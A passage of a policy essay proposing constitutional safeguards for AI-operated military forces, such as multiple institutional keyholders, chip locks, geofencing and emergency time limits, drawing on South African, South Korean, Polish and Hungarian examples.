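A second safeguard would let machines perform a few defensive tasks at all times. Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for AI chips. The chips would lock when their rules expired unless enough governments renewed the rules, but locked chips might still run certain approved programs. For AI forces, the permitted tasks could include shooting down incoming missiles, but not moving through a city or holding a building.

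With both safeguards, keeping the machines off by default seems better as long as a country still has a large human army, because the soldiers could fight an invader while the deputies gathered. If machines replaced most of the soldiers, leaving them off would be much riskier, but a coup could also do much more damage if they were left on.

### Force at home and abroad

The default can differ between foreign and domestic uses of force. Under South Africa's separate rule for national defence, section 203 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (Acts Online, 1996), the president can declare a state of national defence alone but must tell parliament the reasons, the places and the number of people involved. The declaration lapses unless parliament approves it within seven days. With a similar rule for the five keys, the executive could use AI forces against a foreign attack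 for seven days and would then need two more keys to continue. It would need all three keys before using AI forces inside the country.

Forethought goes further and tentatively suggests that AI weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. They could still act inside its borders against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems, but only the human army could fight a human uprising. Soldiers would then still be able to hesitate, which helped in Seoul.

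Governments have strong reasons to stretch the word "invasion" under either rule. Trump's use of the Alien Enemies Act against a gang and Yoon's drone flights over North Korea are recent examples of how far a president may go to find a foreign enemy. So the executive can't be the one to decide which rule applies.

Geofencing, which Forethought lists among its ideas, uses software to keep a machine inside or outside a given area. The stricter rule could then apply anywhere inside the border, whatever the government called its enemy, but it would also cover defence against an invading army. So the executive might have its seven days only within a fixed distance of the frontier, and never near the legislature. This would work less well in countries like South Korea, whose capital is only about 50 kilometres from North Korea. Geofencing depends on the same software and hardware as the keys, so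 it would need the same inspectors.

### Delay, deadlock and obstruction

Legislative chambers can act quickly if they prepare, despite the likely objection that five institutions can't decide fast enough. South Korea's Assembly, for example, took less than three hours to vote against martial law. Some defensive tasks need standing permission because a missile allows only minutes to respond. The operations that most resemble a coup, such as occupying a parliament or arresting a judge, are seldom so urgent.

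Forethought concedes that strict rules may also slow a country's adoption of military AI, and that a democracy has to survive foreign competition for its safeguards to matter. It therefore prefers safeguards that barely reduce military capability. Requiring several approvals before machines are deployed at home would probably qualify, since foreign rivals would gain little from it.

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree is less likely to cause deadlock than it sounds, because one or two holders can't block an operation. Ackerman's final stage gives a minority much more power. In a chamber of 100, 21 members could end an emergency that 79 wanted to continue. Those 21 might demand unrelated favours for their votes, or even sympathize with the attackers.

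Ackerman accepts this because he thinks that repeated devastating attacks would still produce the necessary majority. He prefers it to Poland's rule, under which an emergency lasts 90 days, can be extended once for 60 more, and must then end regardless of circumstances. He argues that making a law without regard for reality encourages people to break it. His escalator suits powers that a government uses against its own residents. It suits foreign wars less well, because the enemy could keep fighting until a fifth of the legislature wanted to stop.

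The hardest problem is how to correct a bad design. If every veto holder must consent to a change, a holder that one party has captured can protect itself forever, just as an honest one can. Under such a rule, President Sulyok, Orbán's appointee, could have vetoed the amendment that removed him from office in Hungary in 2026.

A slower second way to change the rules would reduce this danger. All five holders together could change them at once, while four could do so after an election and a second vote, so one captured holder could delay reform but not prevent it. Péter Magyar's government might have had to wait up to four years while a president it distrusted still commanded the armed forces. During that time three holders could still refuse to release the machines, and the rules could also let them reduce the number of machines. The three could not change who holds the keys, because a government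 might present the removal of a court's key as a new restraint.
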